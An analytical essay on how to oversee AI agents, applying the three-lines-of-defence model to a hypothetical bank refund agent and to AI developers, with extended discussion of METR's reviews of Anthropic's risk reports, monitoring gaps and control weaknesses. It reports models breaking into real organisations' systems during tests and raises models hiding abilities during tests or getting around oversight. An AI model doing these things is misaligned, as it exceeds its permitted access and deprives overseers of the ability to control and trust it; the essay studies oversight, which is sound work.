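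In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before use, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and tell users what they need to know to use it responsibly. It also warns about automation bias, the habit of trusting a system too much because it has worked before. Like Serine's proposal, the framework relies mainly on the organisation's own staff to act on what they find.

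### Starting from a clean sheet

Geoffrey Kovesdy, a principal at the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, thinks this kind of adjustment misses the opportunity to redesign the three lines. He says that risk managers fit each innovation into their old ways of working, and have never "sat down with a clean sheet of paper" to do so. Markham, who also works for Deloitte, interviewed him for *Is It Time to Reimagine Risk Management?*, which first appeared in the Wall Street Journal's CFO Journal on 30 April 2026.

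His argument starts with an AI tool described as cutting the time needed to test a control from 20 hours to five. A company that runs 2,000 such tests a year would save 30,000 hours. Kovesdy imagines first-line managers continuously testing their own controls, including sign-offs and other audit evidence, which would free risk staff and auditors for other work.

The interview doesn't describe the resulting structure, including who would report to the board, who could stop a system against the business's wishes, and who would check the managers' tests. Continuous testing would suit the refund agent's speed, but if the refunds team ran all the tests, the bank would depend on that team to report its own failures. Deloitte also sells advice on such redesigns.

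Kovesdy says risk departments need their own plan for getting AI resources, because a company's central AI team usually puts them behind the parts of the business that earn money when it hands out staff and tools. This advice is useful whatever the structure. A risk officer with no budget may have to use the refunds team's model for her monitor, which may then miss the same forged receipts as the agent. With a separate budget, she could at least choose a different model.

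### A fourth line outside the bank

Arndorfer and Minto thought that the three lines model, written for organisations in general, overlooked the outside inspection that banks in particular already undergo by law. They proposed making supervisors and external auditors a fourth line, with a defined role in the bank's control system. Internal auditors, external auditors and supervisors examine closely related matters with somewhat different aims, so the three would coordinate in what they call a "triangular" relationship. Arndorfer and Minto acknowledged that poor information flows among the three could cause new problems.

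In the refund agent's case, outsiders would have powers that no employee has. An external auditor can ask the card network to confirm payments directly. A supervisor can restrict the bank's business without the consent of the owner or the chief executive, and can see whether other banks have the same fault. Outside pressure also gets information to boards. Wells Fargo's directors did not learn how many employees the bank had dismissed over false accounts until it settled with the authorities.

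JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses show how a fourth line can fail. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, already had examiners on site at the bank. The Senate subcommittee that investigated the trades found that the Chief Investment Office left data on the portfolio out of its routine reports to the OCC and answered questions with general assurances. The OCC failed to notice when some reports stopped arriving and failed to investigate repeated limit breaches in the reports it did receive. The examiners depended on the bank for information, just as the bank's risk staff depended on the traders, and were no quicker than the risk staff to act on a breach.

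A supervisor can avoid some of this by collecting the data itself. If the bank chooses which refunds to hand over, it might supply the day's 57,510 matched cases and leave out the 30 payments without a complaint, perhaps because staff were still working on them. The examiner could then test thousands of refunds without seeing the ones that most needed an explanation. If the examiner draws the sample from the card network's settlement file instead, the bank can't leave those payments out.

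### When supervisors lean on internal auditors

Supervisors, as the fourth line, add little if they get their findings from internal auditors, the third. In March 2026, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported a warning from risk managers that the US was substituting auditors for supervisors, which could compromise independence. The warning fits with the looser guidance on model risk that US agencies issued a month later, but it doesn't establish that supervision has already missed more failures.

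Suppose internal audit misses one in five serious control failures. If a supervisor runs separate tests and also misses one in five, for unrelated reasons, then one failure in 25 gets past both. If the supervisor only reads the auditors' reports, one failure in five still goes undetected, and adding the supervisor as a fourth line gives the bank no more protection than its three internal lines.

Auditors' work could also suffer, because managers who know that the supervisor will act on the audit report have more reason to argue over its wording and less reason to speak openly to the auditors. The auditors' first duty is to the board, which may want a blunt account of a problem before deciding how to fix it.

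Supervisors could avoid this by using internal audit's reports to decide where to look, then repeating part of the work. If the bank's auditors traced 3,000 refunds and passed them all, an examiner could retrace 300 chosen at random, which takes about 50 hours at ten minutes each. If the auditors were right about all 300, the examiner could be 95% confident that they had wrongly passed fewer than about 1% of the 3,000. The examiner should also test some refunds from outside the auditors' sample, because the auditors may have drawn it badly.

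### Supervisors with AI tools of their own

An examiner who reads a few hundred cases cannot monitor agents at dozens of banks. Sheldon Mills, who led the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, recommends giving the regulator AI tools for this work, an approach called an "Agentic Supervisory Model" in *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026). The software would look for patterns across firms and support human supervisors, who would remain in charge.

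Mills describes five roles that people can have as AI takes on more work. They may operate it as a tool, collaborate with it, consult it, approve its actions or observe it. Staff at a bank with the refund agent are observers for ordinary refunds and approvers for those above £500. Mills expects accountability to become harder to trace as people move towards observing, especially where models change and firms depend on outside suppliers. Even so, no firm that contributed to his review argued for changing senior managers' accountability, and he concluded that the overall regulatory framework remained sound.

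His larger concern is risk that no single firm can see. If firms across an industry rely on similar models, data and suppliers, they may all make the same mistake at once, just as a common cause can make all three checks in one bank fail together.

Suppose a gang sends each of 20 banks 12 refund claims a day, all with the same forged receipt layout. A bank that reviews a random 1% of refunds would see one of these claims about every eight days, and its staff might treat it as an isolated error. If all 20 banks sent their samples to the supervisor, it would receive two or three of these claims a day and could warn every bank, provided somebody recognised the first few receipts as forgeries.

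The proposal has some difficulties. The supervisor's software may run on one of the same few models as the banks' agents. The banks would have to supply comparable records, and the regulator would preferably collect some of them directly from card networks. More alerts would also require more investigators and more willingness to act. Decisions on Mills's recommendations rest with the FCA's board and executives. A bank that launches an agent now cannot count on the regulator's software to find the agent's faults.

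### AI developers as a test case

The companies that build agents also use them to build the next ones. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of objections to Anthropic, including that its model Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that this was ordinary business. Using agents this way still creates a control problem that the refund agent does not, because an agent that writes code for training or monitoring systems may be changing the controls on agents like itself. Developers also have no resident supervisors, as banks do, so their experience shows what outsiders can achieve without legal powers.

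Schuett's 2022 paper described how an AI company could adopt the three lines model. Researchers, product teams and their managers would form the first line, since they make the decisions that create risk. The second and third lines would work much as they do in a bank. Schuett expected the model to expose risks that nobody was managing, make existing safeguards more effective and give directors a better view of what managers were doing.

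Schuett developed the case for the third line in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, and a developer may not be able to prevent harm once people are using it. Auditors could find safety practices that don't work, tell the board how much risk the company is really taking, and take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett conceded that auditors slow a company down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they help only if they can recognise bad practices. He called the function an obvious first step that might not be enough.

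The last of those limits is the most serious for an AI company. A bank's auditors can learn how refunds work in a few weeks, but few people have the skills to judge whether a model would hide its abilities during a test, and most of them already work for developers or for the small groups that evaluate models.

### Which developers have an internal audit function

Schuett found internal audit functions at large listed technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but they don't necessarily examine the safety of AI models. Audit departments at listed companies spend much of their time on financial reporting, and they examine model safety only if the board adds it to the audit plan.

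*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) includes an internal review by two named staff members and an outside review. These reviews resemble second-line challenge, which is valuable, but they don't come from an auditor whom the board hires and can meet without managers present. By October 2026 Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public. If it lists on the New York Stock Exchange, it will need an internal audit function within a year of listing, but Nasdaq has no such rule.

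European rules come closer to requiring the full structure. The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks those that sign it to allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks:

- a board committee or other independent body oversees how the company manages the risks;
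- executives and their teams own the risks;
- an executive who does not also run research or product development supports and monitors this work;
- a head of audit or similar person provides assurance, with the support of an internal audit function "or equivalent".

These correspond closely to the board and the three lines. The words "or equivalent" allow a developer to comply without an audit department, and what the code calls for varies with the company and its risks. In many cases it also calls for outside evaluation of models, but a developer can go ahead without it after searching for a qualified evaluator and failing to find one.

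California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out, how the company uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. The law does not require an internal audit function or an independent audit.

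A company that writes its own framework can write it loosely. The critic cited in Mowshowitz charges that Anthropic created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defended both documents as giving the company the flexibility it needs. A developer does need room to change a safety test that no longer works, but an auditor cannot report a breach of a rule that leaves every decision to management.

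### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times. These reviews are the best available evidence of what voluntary outside review can achieve.

Anthropic published the latest assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026), in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the report runs to 186 pages, covers February to July, and raises the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic builds its case from separate claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities they could use without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm if a model did misbehave.

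METR published its view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

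The reason for the conclusion matters to anyone relying on it. An auditor might agree that the refund agent's losses are low, but only because the bank has capped the agent at £20,000 an hour during a trial. That agreement wouldn't support raising the cap. Similarly, METR's agreement applies to models of limited ability, and each more capable model weakens it unless the evidence about safeguards improves.

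Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and couldn't inspect the company's systems or choose their own records to test. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It made no redactions, and its comments led to small changes that didn't alter the conclusions.

The internal version still made a difference, because it contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have had to take METR's word for this, because the examples remained confidential.

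### What outside review added

In May, METR (2026) had also agreed with a conclusion while rejecting the case for it. It was reviewing Anthropic's February report, which claimed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

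This is the "effective challenge" that US bank supervisors ask of model reviewers. A second line could also have found the missing response, but outsiders published the criticism where Anthropic's customers and competitors could read it. METR also recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, which gives the next reviewer something specific to check.

Preparing for an outside reviewer can expose problems before the reviewer sees anything. Anthropic's own search had missed a fourth case of its models breaking into real organisations' systems, and the company found it while collecting test records to share with METR. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

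That result is reassuring, but four known cases make a small test. A scan with a 47% chance of catching each incident of this kind would still catch all four about one time in 20. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the scan might do worse on an incident that looks different. And because a Claude model reviewed the behaviour of other Claude models, it may have some of the same blind spots. Anthropic also had Claude review its August assessment of misalignment, which has the same problem. An outsider could plant altered records among those being scanned and measure how many the scan catches.

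Outside review did not find everything. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (screening software) that guard against chemical and biological misuse, and that the company had not noticed it earlier. Monthly tests with planted requests could have shortened the gap considerably. Such tests are ordinary work for a second line or an internal auditor, while an outside group that reads a report twice a year is badly placed to run them.

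### Where METR depended on the company

Anthropic has since given METR much better access. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic gave up any veto over whether METR publishes the staff's risk analysis. The October review had begun under the older terms.

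Two reports from 5 November show what the new access produced. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. A dispute over whether a model has crossed a threshold matters more than one over the wording of a risk level, because crossing the threshold is supposed to trigger action. The risk can grow while the dispute continues, as JPMorgan's position did while its staff argued about their risk measures.

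The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

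Anthropic's reason is plausible, since the whole industry might become less safe if such details spread. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. It's better that the public knows evidence is missing, but people still have to trust METR's judgement of it.

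Bank supervisors see confidential information and publish little of it, but they can order a bank to change. METR has no such power, so its influence comes mainly from what it can publish, and redactions directly reduce that influence.

Earlier arrangements left companies even more control. Companies could withdraw without public notice from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

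### Whether METR is independent enough

Amodei has compared evaluators embedded in AI companies with the supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison on grounds of independence, staffing and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from the developers but accepts free use of their models. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement, which a bank cannot do with its supervisor.

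Gyges wrote this in September, before the October and November reviews. Those reviews criticised Anthropic's evidence and disputed whether it had crossed a threshold, so METR's ties have not prevented public criticism. Those ties could still affect which questions its staff ask or how strongly they word an answer, and nobody outside can measure that. Gyges also accuses Amodei of making the comparison to sabotage regulation, but the article offers no direct evidence of this.

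The objection about staffing is harder to answer. If six people each read one test record a minute, they would need roughly 700 years of full-time work to get through the 481 million that Anthropic searched, so they have to use software to choose what to read. If they use Anthropic's search tools and models, a fault in either could mislead both the company and its reviewers. Reviewers need at least one search method of their own, even a crude one, and a random sample that no model has filtered.

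The objection about authority applies to any reviewer who works by invitation. A company that dislikes a finding can narrow the next reviewer's access, choose someone else or stop publishing. Doing so would damage its reputation, which may be enough to deter it while risks are low and agreement is easy. That deterrent would be much less likely to work if a reviewer advised the company to withdraw its most profitable model.

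### What the bank should ask of an outside reviewer

A bank already has a supervisor and an external auditor, which gives it an advantage over an AI developer. Neither is likely to examine the refund agent in detail unless someone asks. External auditors look mainly for errors large enough to distort the accounts, and a bank could lose £2.5 million a year through bad refunds without reaching that level.

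The board could commission a separate test. Preparing 200 planted claims takes about 33 hours and tracing 300 refunds takes another 50, so the basic work occupies one person for less than three weeks. That is cheap for an agent that pays out £6.9 million a day. The terms matter more than the hours:

| Term of the review | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer chooses the sample and gets payment data from the card network | The bank can leave out cases it hasn't noticed or can't explain |
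| The reviewer writes the planted claims and keeps them secret until the test ends | Staff or suppliers may prepare the agent for them |
| The report goes to the board before management can edit it | Directors may receive a softened version |
| The report lists what the bank withheld and which findings depend on it | Readers mistake a partial review for a full one |
| Only the board can end the contract early | Managers can remove a reviewer who finds a problem |

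The external reviewer's findings, like internal audit's, expire when the agent gets a new model, so the reviewer should then test the agent again. External review doesn't replace the payment system's limits, because a reviewer who visits twice a year can discover that a limit doesn't work, but only the limit itself can stop a faulty agent within a minute.

The board must also decide what would make it bring in the supervisor. Good reasons include a failed hard limit, a false record the bank can't explain, and a disagreement between the owner and the risk officer over whether to restart the agent. Writing these down before launch makes it harder for managers to argue later that a case is too small to report.

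### Matching the failures to the proposals

The proposals for the whole structure address different failures, and some of them can be combined.

| Failure | Proposals that address it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts faster than people can review | Serine's boundaries and triggers in the workflow, if software enforces them; Kovesdy's continuous testing | Refunds of normal size that go to the wrong people |
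| The agent writes the evidence about itself | Serine's evidence requirements; external auditors who collect records from third parties | Reasons that appear only in the agent's case note |
| One cause defeats all three checks | Kovesdy's separate AI resources for risk staff; outside reviewers who plant false claims | Outsiders who use the same model as the bank |
| Risk staff see a breach but do not force a halt | A fourth line with legal powers, as Arndorfer and Minto propose | Supervisors who also hesitate, as the OCC did |
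| Managers filter what the board learns | Schuett's internal audit function; the assurance role in the EU code; a fourth line | Auditors whom senior managers have captured |
| A safeguard stops working and nobody notices | Auditors who test controls in operation, as Serine and Schuett advise | Faults that no one thought to test for |
| The same fault affects many companies | The AI tools for supervisors that Mills recommends | Tools that depend on the same few models and suppliers |
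| Supervisors rely on the bank's own auditors | Supervisors who draw their own samples and repeat some audit work | Whether supervisors have enough staff to do it |
| Outside reviewers see only what the company allows | Legal powers to demand records; public statements of what the company withheld | Evidence that other experts still cannot examine |
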